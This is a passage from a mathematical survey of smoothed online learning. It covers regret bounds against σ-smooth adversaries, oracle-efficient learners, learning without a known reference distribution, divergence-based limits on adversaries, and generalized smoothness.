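A short calculation gives a version with explicit constants. Let N = Tk be the number of reference points, and choose a cover with ε = 1/(2N), which needs at most (82N)^D rules. Suppose some disagreement region catches at least m of the N points. Now imagine N further draws from Q. The region misses all of them with probability at least 1/2, because it expects to catch at most half a point. All its points then lie in one half of a sample of 2N. A random split of the sample into halves does this to a given set of m or more points with probability at most 2^{−m}. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension D labels 2N points in at most (2eN/D)^D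 ways, so the disagreement regions pick out at most the square of that many different subsets. Hence

P(some region catches at least m reference points) ≤ 2 · (2eN/D)^{2D} · 2^{−m}.

If δ is the allowed probability that this count is too large, the regret is at most

√((DT/2) ln(82N)) + 2D log₂(2eN/D) + log₂(2/δ),

except with probability δ + T(1 − σ)^k. The table evaluates this for T = 10,000 and δ = 0.001.

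| σ | VC dimension D | Reference points per round | Hedge's regret | Cost of the cover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1,840 | 325 | 64 | 389 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1,840 | 1,078 | 519 | 1,597 |
| 3.9 · 10⁻¹¹ | 11 | 4.8 · 10¹¹ | 1,493 | 1,134 | 2,627 |

For thresholds on [0,1] with uniform Q, the grid argument gives 275, compared with 389 in the first row. The coupling replaces each of the adversary's points with 1,840 reference points, so a region of Q-probability σ/T contains on average at most one of the adversary's points but about 18 reference points. The coupling introduces this factor of 2 ln T, but its argument covers every class of finite VC dimension.

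Block and colleagues use the coupling differently, which also explains the form of the bound. When the adversary's points lie among N reference points, only the labellings of those N points matter, and there are at most (eN/D)^D. A shattered tree needs a different labelling for every path, so the Littlestone dimension of H on these points is at most D log₂(eN/D). Substituting this for L in the worst-case rate √(LT) gives √(TD ln(T/σ)) up to logarithms of T. The argument is not constructive, but it extends to rules with real-valued outputs.

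Smoothness cannot help more than this in general, although particular classes may do better. The class of rules that output 1 at a single point has Littlestone dimension 1 and regret of order √T however small σ is. Building the cover for Hedge requires knowing Q, but later work such as *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) drops this assumption. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) relaxes the limit on the density by extending the coupling to adversaries limited only by an f-divergence.

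### The lower bound

Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that for every D and σ with Dσ ≤ 1, some class of VC dimension D forces regret of order at least

√(TD ln(1/(Dσ))).

The following construction makes a smooth adversary's randomness useless to the learner. It divides [0,1] into 1/σ cells of length σ and groups neighbouring cells into D blocks of equal size. Each rule has one threshold per block, placed at the edge of a cell. The class of these rules has VC dimension D because the possible thresholds in each block contribute 1.

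The adversary always uses the uniform distribution on a single cell, which is exactly σ-smooth. Every rule is constant on each cell, so the point's position within the cell doesn't matter. The adversary can therefore choose cells as precisely as a worst-case adversary chooses points, and it can run a binary search in each block in turn. Each search takes about log₂(1/(Dσ)) steps, so the Littlestone dimension L is about D log₂(1/(Dσ)). For example, with σ = 1/1,024 and D = 4, there are four blocks of 256 cells, each search takes eight steps, and L = 32.

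On a realizable stream these searches would force only L/2 expected errors. To force regret of order √(LT), the adversary spends T/L rounds on each step, showing the same cell every time and labelling it by fair coins. Any learner errs in half of these rounds on average. As with the coin tosses used earlier to compare adaptive and oblivious regret, a rule that matches the more frequent label errs about 0.4√(T/L) times fewer. The search then continues in the direction of that label, so a single rule matches the more frequent label in all L steps. Its total advantage is

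L · 0.4√(T/L) = 0.4√(LT),

or about 226 errors in 10,000 rounds when L = 32. The adversary can toss all its coins before the game, so the lower bound holds for oblivious adversaries too. Adapting to the past therefore gains a smooth adversary at most logarithmic factors on the hardest classes.

For thresholds with σ = 0.01, there are 100 cells, and the adversary can complete six steps, forcing a regret of about 98 over 10,000 rounds. Hedge on a grid guarantees a regret of at most about 275 over the same number of rounds.

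### Exponentially small σ in high dimensions

In high dimensions, σ is tiny even for adversaries with little control. If Q is uniform on the unit cube and the adversary confines each coordinate to half its range, then σ = 2^{−d}, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for d = 100. The regret bound remains useful because it depends on σ only through ln(1/σ), which equals d ln(1/c) when σ = c^d for a constant c below 1. Halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so their regret is then of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round becomes small once T is well above d².

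The last two rows of the table show how the bound for halfspaces in ten dimensions changes with σ. The smaller value of σ corresponds to noise of width 0.1 in every coordinate. It is about 260 million times smaller than the other value, 0.01, but the bound rises only from 1,597 to 2,627.

For noise, even this overstates the difficulty. The density bound alone allows the adversary to hit a strip of width w with probability of order w/γ^d, while the true probability is of order w/γ. The strip argument from the noise model therefore gives regret of order √(dT ln(dT/γ)), which saves a factor of about √d. The difficulty depends on how much probability the adversary can put on disagreement regions, which the density ratio can measure crudely. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that a class of finite VC dimension remains learnable against oblivious adversaries if the limit relative to Q applies only to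 these regions.

Small σ has a far larger effect on computing time. In the last row of the table, the cover may contain about 10¹⁹³ rules, so no computer could run Hedge by storing a weight for each. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order √(TD/√σ), up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows as a power of 1/σ, so it is exponential in d when σ = c^d. For σ = 3.9 · 10⁻¹¹ and D = 11, this expression falls below T only after about 1.8 million rounds.

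## Learners with limited computing power or an unknown reference distribution

Hedge needs a cover whose size is exponential in the VC dimension D, and the learner must know the reference distribution Q to build it. A learner can avoid using such a large cover or work without knowing Q, but in either case its regret bound generally grows with a power of 1/σ instead of ln(1/σ).

### Optimization oracles

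An optimization oracle is a routine that takes a list of labelled points, possibly weighted, and returns the rule in H with the smallest total error on that list. This task is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Most machine-learning software performs it, at least approximately, when training a model, so researchers take the oracle as given and ask how much more an online learner needs. Block and colleagues count one unit of time for each call to the oracle and one for each point that the learner adds to the list or changes.

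This convention hides how hard the oracle's computation can be. For halfspaces, finding the rule with the fewest errors on arbitrary data is NP-hard. But the learners described next call the oracle only on points drawn from Q or from smooth distributions. Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) point out that the oracle therefore has to work only on typical inputs.

Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that a learner facing an unrestricted adversary, even with an oracle for N rules, needs time of order √N, in general, to obtain any useful regret bound.

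### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

A simple learner calls the oracle on all past examples and predicts with the rule it returns. This learner is deterministic, so it can fail even with two rules. Follow-the-perturbed-leader, which goes back to work by Hannan in 1957, avoids this. In every round, it draws new made-up examples with random labels and adds them to the past examples before calling the oracle.

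The number n of made-up examples has to balance two costs. Suppose the rules are "always 0" and "always 1", so that the oracle returns the majority label of all the real and made-up examples. One more real example changes the majority only if the vote is as close as possible, which has probability at most about 0.8/√n. But the made-up labels also favour one of the rules by chance, which costs the learner about 0.4√n errors on average. The standard analysis adds the two costs:

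regret ≤ 0.8T/√n + 0.4√n.

The regret bound is smallest at n = 2T, where it is about 1.13√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner uses 20,000 made-up examples per call, and its regret is at most about 113, compared with 59 for Hedge on the same two rules.

A similar calculation shows how σ enters. Let Q be uniform on 1/σ points, and let the learner draw made-up points from Q and label them by fair coins. The algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues takes their number from a Poisson distribution with mean n. This makes the number of copies of each labelled point an independent Poisson variable with mean nσ/2, which fluctuates by about √(nσ). A real example adds one copy of one labelled point, so it changes the distribution of the oracle's input by an amount of order 1/√(nσ). The random labels cost an amount of order √(Dn). The sum

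T/√(nσ) + √(Dn)

is smallest when n is about T/√(Dσ), and the regret is then of order √(T√(D/σ)).

Haghtalab and colleagues prove this bound for finite domains. In an infinite domain, a real point almost never coincides with a made-up one, so their proof uses the coupling to show that a rule fitted to made-up points also does well on a fresh point from a smooth distribution. This gives the rate √(TD/√σ) mentioned earlier.

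### Two papers on efficient learners

Block and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time, and each paper gives two algorithms. One is a version of follow-the-perturbed-leader that calls the oracle once per round and is proper, meaning it commits to a rule in H before it sees the point.

The other algorithm calls the oracle twice, using made-up examples in place of future rounds. One call labels the current point 0 and the other labels it 1. The learner favors the label that allows the smaller total error. The algorithm is improper because it must see the point before choosing how to predict, but it also works for real-valued predictions.

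The table gives the rates for binary labels and omits constants and logarithms of T. The last column gives the number of rounds after which average regret falls to 10% when D = 10 and σ = 10⁻⁶.

| Learner | Regret | Oracle calls per round | Time per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge on a cover | √(TD ln(1/σ)) | none | exponential in D | 14,000 |
| Perturbed leader, Haghtalab and colleagues | √(TD/√σ) | 1 | T/√σ | 1 million |
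| Perturbed leader, Block and colleagues | √(TD/σ) | 1 | T/√σ | 1 billion |
| Two-call learner, both papers | √(TD/σ) | 2 | T/σ | 1 billion |

Haghtalab and colleagues attribute their better rate mainly to binary labels. If a point has a σ-smooth distribution, the pair of point and label is σ/2-smooth, so made-up examples can imitate both the point and its label.

### The gap between efficient and unlimited learners

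Both papers also show that an oracle-based learner's running time or regret must grow with a power of 1/σ. On a domain of 1/σ equally likely points, smoothness rules out no distribution, so worst-case hardness still applies. Block and colleagues adapt Hazan and Koren's method to prove that any proper learner with an oracle needs total time of order at least 1/√σ. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a learner whose running time grows more slowly than √(D/σ) has regret of order at least √(T√(D/σ)), which matches the finite-domain calculation.

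These bounds do not rule out a learner that takes time of order 1/σ and still has regret logarithmic in 1/σ. Haghtalab and colleagues show that algorithms of the two types in the table cannot achieve regret below √(TD/√σ), so such a learner would have to be of a different type. Block and colleagues leave open how well the best improper learner can do.

### An efficient learner for realizable halfspaces

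A learner can avoid this gap if it has more information about the class than an oracle provides. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (Block and Simchowitz, 2022) studies halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin. The points lie in the d-dimensional unit ball, Q is uniform on the ball, and some halfspace fits all the labels.

Each halfspace has a weight vector w and labels x as 1 if the inner product of w and x is positive. The vectors of length at most 1 that fit all the labels so far form a convex set called the version space. In each round, the learner computes the largest ellipsoid inside the version space and predicts with the vector at its centre. Computing this ellipsoid takes time polynomial in d and the number of past points.

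A short argument shows why this learner makes few errors:

1. An error at x means that the correct vector and the centre lie on opposite sides of the plane of vectors perpendicular to x. The new version space loses the centre's side, and by a classical result on cutting planes, the largest ellipsoid shrinks in volume by at least a constant factor.
2. If no point has landed within η of the true boundary, the version space still contains a ball of radius η/2. The volume of the ellipsoid is then at least (η/2)^d times that of the unit ball, so the number of errors is at most of order d ln(2/η).
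3. A σ-smooth distribution hits that strip with probability at most η√d/σ. If η is a small multiple of σ/(T√d), probably no point lands there in all T rounds.

The number of errors is therefore of order d ln(dT/σ). For d = 10, T = 10,000 and σ = 3.9 · 10⁻¹¹, the value from the ten-dimensional noise example, this expression is about 355. The best perturbed leader's rate, √(TD/√σ), gives about 127,000, more than the number of rounds. Both figures omit constants.

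Block and Simchowitz use a different proof, state their rate as ln(T/σ), and give lower bounds showing that it is nearly optimal. Some dependence on ln(1/σ) is unavoidable, as it is for thresholds, because an adversary in the plane can run a binary search for the angle of the boundary, using wedges that each contain a fraction σ of the disc.

The algorithm requires realizable labels, because a single wrong label can permanently remove the best vector from the version space. For streams with some corrupted labels, Block and Simchowitz analyse the perceptron, a classical algorithm that adjusts w after each error. Its regret grows as a power of a smoothness parameter rather than logarithmically.

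### Why the adversary gains when Q is unknown

All the learners so far know Q or can sample from it. A σ-smooth adversary becomes much stronger if the learner knows only that some reference distribution exists. This is already true for thresholds on [0,1] with realizable labels. The adversary can prepare the following stream:

1. It tosses K coins and writes down the path m_1, …, m_K of the binary search they produce, with a threshold θ that fits all the labels.
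2. It lets Q put probability w on each m_k and the remaining 1 − Kw on the point 0, which always has label 0.
3. In each round, it shows the next point of the path with probability w/σ, and otherwise it shows 0.

This adversary is σ-smooth as long as Kw ≤ 1 − σ. A new point of the path appears in about Tw/σ rounds, and the learner, for whom its label is a fresh coin toss, errs half the time. A large w makes new points appear more often, but it also limits how many the path can have. The two limits meet at

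K = √((1 − σ)T/σ).

For T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, the path has 995 points, a new point appears in about one round in ten, and the learner makes about 490 errors.

A learner that knew Q would make almost no errors. It could see the whole path in advance and infer labels from it, because m_{k+1} lies to the left of m_k exactly when the label of m_k is 1. On any realizable stream for thresholds with these values of T and σ, a learner that always splits the remaining interval at its median under Q makes at most about 21 errors on average, because each error halves the interval's probability under Q. Without knowing Q, the learner can't tell which of the infinitely many possible splits will matter, and its data show only where points have already appeared.

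Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, describes this kind of strategy in general terms. The adversary could jump outright to a new region of the space about 1/σ times. But it does better by mixing a few new points in with familiar ones, because each new region then uses up less of Q. In the threshold example, outright jumps would force only about 50 errors. For every D, some class of VC dimension D forces an expected number of errors of at least

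the smaller of (1/12)√(DT(1 − σ)/σ) and T/24,

even on realizable streams. Blanchard credits Block, Rakhlin and Shetty with obtaining the same bound.

### How often the adversary can reach unseen regions

In the realizable case, ordinary ERM matches this lower bound up to logarithms. Let A_t be the region where the learner's current rule differs from the true one. The learner errs only if z_t lands in A_t, and no earlier point lies there because the rule fits all past data. The coupling and VC theory imply that, with high probability, the probabilities of A_t in earlier rounds sum to at most B, where B is of order D ln(T/σ). If the sum were larger, an earlier point would almost certainly have landed in A_t.

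The rest of the argument comes from *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026). At each point in the space, we add up the densities relative to Q that the adversary used in earlier rounds, and we choose a level L.

- Where the sum exceeds L/σ, the current density is at most 1/L of it, since smoothness caps that density at 1/σ. This part of A_t has probability at most B/L in round t, which adds up to at most TB/L over the game.
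- Where the sum is still below L/σ, the adversary can add only about L/σ in total before the place leaves this category. Averaging over Q, such places contribute about L/σ over the whole game.

Choosing L = √(TBσ) makes the two contributions equal, so the expected number of errors is at most about 2√(TB/σ). The argument uses Q only in the analysis, not to choose predictions.

Block, Rakhlin and Shetty were the first to prove that ERM works without knowing the reference distribution Q, in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (2024). Their result also allows noisy labels, provided some function in the class gives the correct average label at every point. Blanchard quotes a version in which the regret grows as 1/σ, while Chen and Yu cite another theorem from the same paper with the better rate 1/√σ. Chen and Yu also add a factor for the noise level that was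 missing from the original analysis.

### Arbitrary labels

With arbitrary labels, plain ERM fails, and no single rule need fit the past. Blanchard's first algorithm, Cover, divides the game into epochs. At the start of each epoch it lists every labelling that H allows on the points seen so far, keeps one rule for each, and runs Hedge on these rules. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma their number is at most of order T^D. Past points take over the role of Q, and the cover is good enough except in the limited number of epochs in which the adversary moves to unfamiliar regions. The regret is of order

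(DT²/σ)^{1/3},

up to logarithms. A second algorithm, R-Cover, improves on this by repeatedly splitting the game in half. For each labelling of the points in the first half, it starts a copy of itself on the second half, and it uses a version of Hedge to choose among the copies. Its regret is at most a constant times (ln T)^{5/2} √(DT/σ), so it matches the lower bound up to logarithms, and it needs to know neither Q nor σ.

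For regression, where the learner predicts a number, Blanchard bounds only the oblivious regret, which compares the learner with the function that has the smallest expected loss. Chen and Yu bound the adaptive regret for squared loss when the labels lie between −1 and 1. They measure a class of functions by its pseudo-dimension d, which is the VC dimension of the regions below the functions' graphs.

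The Hedge-Cover algorithm runs Hedge on experts that base most of their predictions on their own earlier ones. It puts the functions in a fixed order and rounds their values to a grid of m = 2T numbers. Each expert has preset predictions for some rounds. In every other round, it predicts with the first function that agrees with all of its own earlier predictions. For every target function f, some expert reproduces f exactly, because its presets can correct it in just those rounds where it would otherwise differ from f.

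There are (m + 1)^T experts, far too many for Hedge to start with equal weights. Chen and Yu instead give an expert with k presets an initial weight proportional to

1 / [ (k + 1)² · (m + 1)^k · C(T, k) ],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of T. The second and third factors allow for the number of experts with k presets, and the first keeps the total weight finite. Hedge's regret against an expert depends on the logarithm of 1 over its initial share of the weight. In a game of 10,000 rounds, this logarithm is about 181 for an expert with ten presets, compared with about 99,000 under equal weights.

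For squared loss, Hedge can use a constant learning rate, which gives regret of order k ln T against an expert with k presets. Representing f requires one preset each time a new point lands where the selected function differs from f. By the argument about accumulated density, this happens on the order of √(dT/σ) times, up to logarithms, so the regret is of the same order. With the 0–1 loss of classification, the same weights would give a weaker regret bound of √(Tk ln T), which is of order T^{3/4}.

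Chen and Yu prove a regret lower bound of order √(d(1/σ − 1)T) for linear functions in d ≥ 2 dimensions, with outputs cut off at −1 and 1. A ln(1/σ) dependence is therefore impossible even for this simple class. They divide the space into about d/2 planes and run a separate search in each. Each search has about √(T/(dσ)) steps, and every step adds at least half a unit of regret. If d = 1 or σ = 1, their lower bound grows only logarithmically with T.

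The three results without Q rest on different assumptions:

| Method | Labels | Class | Points must be smooth given | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Correct on average for some function in the class | VC dimension D | All past points and labels | √(DT/σ) |
| R-Cover, classification | Arbitrary | VC dimension D | All past points and labels | √(DT/σ) |
| Hedge-Cover, squared loss | Arbitrary, between −1 and 1 | Pseudo-dimension d | Past points only | √(dT/σ) |

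Smoothness given only the past points is a weaker requirement, because earlier labels can then reveal where later points will fall. Chen and Yu construct a stream of this kind on which ERM's error grows in proportion to T. Blanchard's regression result covers some classes with infinite pseudo-dimension. R-Cover and Hedge-Cover are impractical because both maintain enormous numbers of experts.

### Oracle-based learners without Q

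Follow-the-perturbed-leader seems to need Q to generate made-up points. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* replaces these with the points the learner has already seen. Before each oracle call, the learner adds a second copy of every past point, with a random label and a weight drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A bound on how often new points can fall in unfamiliar regions again extends the guarantee from past points to the next one. The learner makes one oracle call per round and does not need to know Q, σ or T. Voitovych, Block, Rakhlin and Shetty, who wrote the paper, credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with proposing this form of noise and say they verified all the claims themselves.

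The regret is of order D√(T/σ), up to logarithms. The next table compares this rate with the others for binary labels, again omitting constants and logarithms of T. Its numbers are calculated for T = 1,000,000, D = 10 and σ = 0.01.

| | Unlimited computing time | One oracle call per round |
|---|---|---|
| Q known | √(TD ln(1/σ)) ≈ 6,800 | √(TD/√σ) = 10,000 |
| Q unknown | √(TD/σ) ≈ 31,600 | D√(T/σ) = 100,000 |

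When Q is unknown, limited computing time no longer worsens the dependence on σ. It adds only a factor of √D to the bound, and even that may be avoidable. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) analyses nearly the same algorithm for σ = 1, where the points come independently from an unknown distribution but an adversary picks the labels. It obtains a bound of √(TD), up to logarithmic factors. The proof bounds the probability of the region where rules with nearly the smallest perturbed error disagree. Such regions can form a family of infinite VC dimension even when D = 1, so the proof does not carry over directly to smooth adversaries.

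## Which distances between distributions make learning possible

A limit on the density ratio excludes some adversaries that look harmless. Suppose the adversary picks a centre a on the line, and the data point is drawn from a Gaussian with mean a and standard deviation 1. If Q is the same Gaussian centred at 0, the density ratio at x is exp(ax − a²/2), which has no upper limit, so the adversary is not σ-smooth with respect to Q for any σ. Other measures of distance stay finite. For a = 2, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 2 and the chi-squared divergence is about 54. A fixed limit on such a distance between Q and each round's distribution may or may not be enough for learning, depending on which distance is used.

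### A small share of exact points

*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, by Adam Block and Yury Polyanskiy, gives a simple counterexample for thresholds on [0,1] with uniform Q. The adversary again prepares a random binary search before the game and labels all points by a threshold consistent with that search. In round t, the adversary shows the t-th point of the search with probability δ and a uniformly random point otherwise.

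When a search point appears, the learner has a 50% chance of predicting its label correctly, unless an earlier uniform point fell in the current search interval and revealed something about the label. The interval halves every round, so this information prevents at most δ errors in total. The learner therefore makes about δT/2 errors. For δ = 0.05, that is 250 errors when T = 10,000, and the average regret stays near 2.5% as T grows.

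The total variation distance between each round's distribution and Q is exactly δ, so a fixed limit on total variation, however small, does not make thresholds learnable.

### The price of concentrated mass

The same adversary can prevent learning under some f-divergences but not others. Suppose P puts mass m on a set where its density ratio to Q is r. The set has probability m/r under Q, so it contributes (m/r)·f(r) to the divergence, or f(r)/r per unit of mass. If the slope of f is bounded, f(r)/r stays bounded as r grows, so the adversary can put a fixed share of its points on sets with arbitrarily small probability under Q while keeping the divergence bounded. If the slope grows without limit, so does f(r)/r, and a bound on the divergence forces that share to zero as the sets shrink.

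The table writes each f so that its minimum is 0, at r = 1, which doesn't change the divergence. The adversary has a budget of 1. It draws 95% of its points uniformly from [0,1] and the other 5% uniformly from a short interval. The last two columns, calculated from the definitions, give the shortest interval the budget allows and the number of binary-search steps before the interval reaches that length.

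| Divergence | f(r) | Slope for r > 1 | Shortest interval | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | \|r − 1\|/2 | 1/2 | no limit | no limit |
| Squared Hellinger | (√r − 1)² | 1 − 1/√r, below 1 | no limit | no limit |
| KL | r ln r − r + 1 | ln r | 4 · 10⁻¹¹ | 34 |
| Chi-squared | (r − 1)² | 2(r − 1) | 0.0025 | 8 |

Block and Polyanskiy prove that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable if the slope is unbounded, but that if the slope is bounded, some adversary within the budget forces regret proportional to T on thresholds.

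### Approximate rejection sampling

The positive half of this result extends the coupling that places a smooth adversary's points among reference points drawn from Q. The coupling's marking rule is rejection sampling, which needs a bounded density ratio of P to Q. Block and Polyanskiy choose a cap M, ignore the part of P where the ratio exceeds M, and apply the marking rule to the rest. Mass where the ratio is large adds heavily to the divergence, so the ignored part has probability at most 2D_f/f′(M/2), where D_f is the divergence of P from Q and f′ is the slope of f.

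The selected point then has a distribution within ε of P in total variation if the number of reference points is at least

n = (2/(1 − ε)) · ln(2/ε) · (f′)⁻¹(4D_f/ε),

where (f′)⁻¹(u) is the ratio at which the slope reaches u. For D_f = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 140 reference points under chi-squared divergence but 1.6 · 10¹⁸ under KL divergence, whose slope grows only logarithmically.

No other way of selecting a point could do much better in general. A point chosen from n reference points lands in a set A only if at least one of them does, which has probability at most nQ(A). The density ratio of its distribution to Q is therefore at most n, so that distribution cannot match P where P's ratio exceeds n. From this, Block and Polyanskiy derive a lower bound on n of ½(f′)⁻¹(D_f/(2ε)) for the worst pairs of distributions. The two bounds have the same form, but for KL divergence the constants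 are in an exponent, so the bounds can be far apart. In the example above, the lower bound is only 74.

### Regret under a divergence limit

Let b be the adversary's budget, so that D_f(P_t‖Q) ≤ b in every round. Applying the coupling round by round costs the learner at most about εT for the ignored parts, and the rest of the stream behaves like a smooth one. For a class of VC dimension D, the regret is at most of order

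√(TD ln T) + εT + √(TD ln(T · (f′)⁻¹(b/ε))),

for whichever ε makes this smallest. Under chi-squared divergence, (f′)⁻¹(b/ε) is about b/ε, so ε can be 1/T at almost no cost, and the rate is nearly the same as for a bounded density ratio. Under KL divergence, the logarithm of (f′)⁻¹(b/ε) is b/ε itself. Balancing εT against √(TDb/ε) gives regret of order T^{2/3}(Db)^{1/3}.

Learners that call an optimization oracle also work, but with larger losses. The next table omits constants and logarithms of T, and its numbers are for T = 1,000,000 and D = 10. All three rows can describe the same adversary, because a 0.01-smooth adversary has chi-squared divergence at most 99 and KL divergence at most 4.6.

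| Limit | Unlimited computing time | Two oracle calls per round | One oracle call per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 1/σ | √(TD ln(1/σ)) ≈ 6,800 | √(TD/σ) ≈ 31,600 | √(TD/√σ) = 10,000 |
| Chi-squared at most b | √(TD ln b) ≈ 6,800 | T^{2/3}(Db)^{1/3} ≈ 100,000 | √D · T^{5/7}b^{1/7} ≈ 118,000 |
| KL at most b | T^{2/3}(Db)^{1/3} ≈ 36,000 | bT/ln T ≈ 333,000 | open |

Block and Polyanskiy also leave open whether the KL rate for unlimited computing time can be improved. If the adversary uses a share ε of its points for a binary search, the KL budget allows about b/(ε ln 2) steps, and each step takes about 1/ε rounds. The search lasts all T rounds when ε is about √(b/(T ln 2)), and it then forces about 0.6√(bT) errors. That is about 1,300 in the table's example, which is too far below the upper bound to settle the question.

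### Wasserstein distance

The counterexample also works for Wasserstein distance. We can turn Q into the adversary's mixture by leaving a share 1 − δ of the mass in place and moving the rest to the current search point. No mass moves further than the diameter of the space, so the Wasserstein distance is at most δ times the diameter. A fixed Wasserstein budget therefore does not guarantee vanishing average regret for 0–1 loss.

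An adversary that gathers only nearby mass does far more damage with the same budget. Let Q be uniform on [0,1], and let the adversary move everything within distance r of the search point m onto m. This moves a share 2r of the mass by r/2 on average, so the average shift over all points is r². With a budget of 0.01, r can be 0.1, and a fifth of all points land on m. If the adversary searches only within [0.45, 0.55], no other points fall in that interval, so their labels give no information about where the threshold lies within it. The learner makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 rounds on average, while some threshold makes none. In general, an adversary with a small budget w can force average regret of √w.

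No point moves further than 0.1 in this example, so a limit on individual shifts would not help the learner either. The problem is the 0–1 loss, which can jump from 0 to 1 when a point crosses the boundary, however small the move. For losses that change only gradually as the point moves, a Wasserstein limit does bound how much the shifts can increase the loss.

### The exact condition for all classes at once

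A single property separates the limits that work from those that fail. A family of distributions is generalized smooth if there are a reference distribution Q and a function ρ, with ρ(a) → 0 as a → 0, such that

P(A) ≤ ρ(Q(A))

for every set A and every P in the family. Sets that are small under Q must then be small under every distribution the adversary may choose. For σ-smooth distributions, ρ(a) = a/σ. A chi-squared budget of b gives ρ(a) = a + √(ba), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and a KL budget of b gives (b + ln 2)/ln(1/a), which also tends to 0 but very slowly. A total variation budget of δ allows P(A) = δ even when Q(A) = 0, so no suitable ρ exists.

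Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that generalized smoothness is enough to make every class of finite VC dimension learnable, even against adaptive adversaries. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, prove the converse. If a family is not generalized smooth, there are infinitely many disjoint sets, each of which has probability at least some fixed ε under some permitted distribution. Suppose each set is assigned a different rational number, and the rule h_r answers 1 on all sets whose number is at most r. These rules are thresholds on the sets ordered by number, so they have VC dimension 1. The adversary runs a binary search through the rational numbers and hits the set it wants with probability at least ε, which forces on the order of εT errors over T rounds.

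The converse holds even if success only requires the average error on realizable streams to tend to 0, at a speed that may depend on the adversary. If a family permits this for every class of VC dimension 1, it is generalized smooth and therefore permits explicit regret bounds for every class of finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues also give algorithms that achieve such bounds without taking the family as input.

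### Conditions for a single class

A particular class of rules can still be learned when the family of distributions is not generalized smooth. Suppose the points lie in the unit square and the rules are cut-offs on the horizontal coordinate. In each round the adversary picks a height, and a point is drawn uniformly from the horizontal segment at that height. The family is not generalized smooth, because segments at different heights are disjoint and the adversary can put all the probability on any one of them. But the horizontal coordinate is always uniform, so the cut-offs are as easy to learn as with independent data.

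Blanchard and Kpotufe characterize which combinations of rule class and distribution family make learning possible. Their conditions concern how much probability the adversary can place on regions where two rules in the class disagree.

For oblivious adversaries, they generalize Littlestone's tree. Each internal node holds a distribution, either a permitted one or a mixture of permitted ones, and each branch holds a rule. At tolerance ε, the tree must meet two conditions:

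- The rules on the two branches leaving a node disagree with probability at least ε under the node's distribution.
- Every rule further down a branch agrees with the rule on that branch, except with probability at most ε/3 under the same distribution.

The dimension at tolerance ε is the depth of the deepest such tree. If the adversary may use any distribution, it can put all the mass at each node on one point, and the dimension equals the ordinary Littlestone dimension. A class of finite VC dimension is learnable against oblivious adversaries exactly when its dimension at tolerance ε is finite for every ε > 0.

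An adversary with arbitrarily deep trees can walk down a random path, spending one round at each node and labelling the point with the rule on the branch it takes. The rules on a node's two branches disagree on the point with probability at least ε. When they disagree, the learner errs half the time, so it makes about εT/2 errors over T rounds. The rule at the end of the path, however, fits almost all the labels. To prove this fit, Blanchard and Kpotufe show that a deep enough tree contains a shallower one in which a much smaller number replaces ε/3.

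For classes of infinite VC dimension, finite tree dimensions are necessary for learnability but not sufficient. Blanchard and Kpotufe construct a class that has finite tree dimensions and finite covers of bounded size but is not learnable. They leave open what the correct condition is for such classes.

### Critical regions for adaptive adversaries

Disagreement between fixed pairs of rules is not enough to describe an adaptive adversary. For example, let each point be a finite sequence of numbers from [0,1]. For each sequence v, let the rule h_v equal 1 on the initial segments of v and 0 elsewhere. These rules have VC dimension 1. In each round the adversary picks a sequence, and one uniformly random number is appended to it.

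Against an oblivious adversary, predicting 0 in every round gives no regret here. Any rule fixed in advance answers 1 with probability zero, because the appended number would have to match one particular value. An adaptive adversary labels each new sequence by a fair coin toss. If the label is 1, it extends that sequence in the next round, and otherwise it extends the same one as before. All the sequences labeled 1 are then initial segments of the last of them, so some rule fits every label, while the learner errs T/2 times on average. In every round some rules disagree on the point just drawn, even though any two given rules disagree with probability zero.

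Blanchard and Kpotufe use critical regions, defined recursively for a tolerance ε, to determine which pairs of a rule class and a family of permitted distributions are learnable. A set of labelled examples has level at least 0 if some rule in the class fits it. Its critical region for level k contains every point x for which adding x with either label, 0 or 1, gives a set of level at least k − 1. The original set has level at least k if some permitted distribution gives this region probability at least ε. Let k(ε) be the highest level that any set of examples reaches. A pair is learnable against adaptive adversaries exactly when k(ε) is finite for every ε > 0, whatever the VC dimension.

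On realizable streams, the learner follows Littlestone's algorithm with levels in place of dimensions. It predicts the label that would leave the examples at the higher level. Suppose the examples seen so far have level k. The points where both labels would preserve level k then have probability below ε under every permitted distribution, or the level would be k + 1. At all other points, an error lowers the level by at least one. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

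k(ε) + εT.

With arbitrary labels, the regret is at most of order εT + √((k(ε) + 1)T ln T). For smooth adversaries and those with a limited f-divergence, this bound matches the known upper bounds up to logarithmic factors in T. Blanchard and Kpotufe do not expect the bound to be tight in general, since their lower bound is only of order min(k(ε), εT), for the best choice of ε.

### Thresholds with bounded noise

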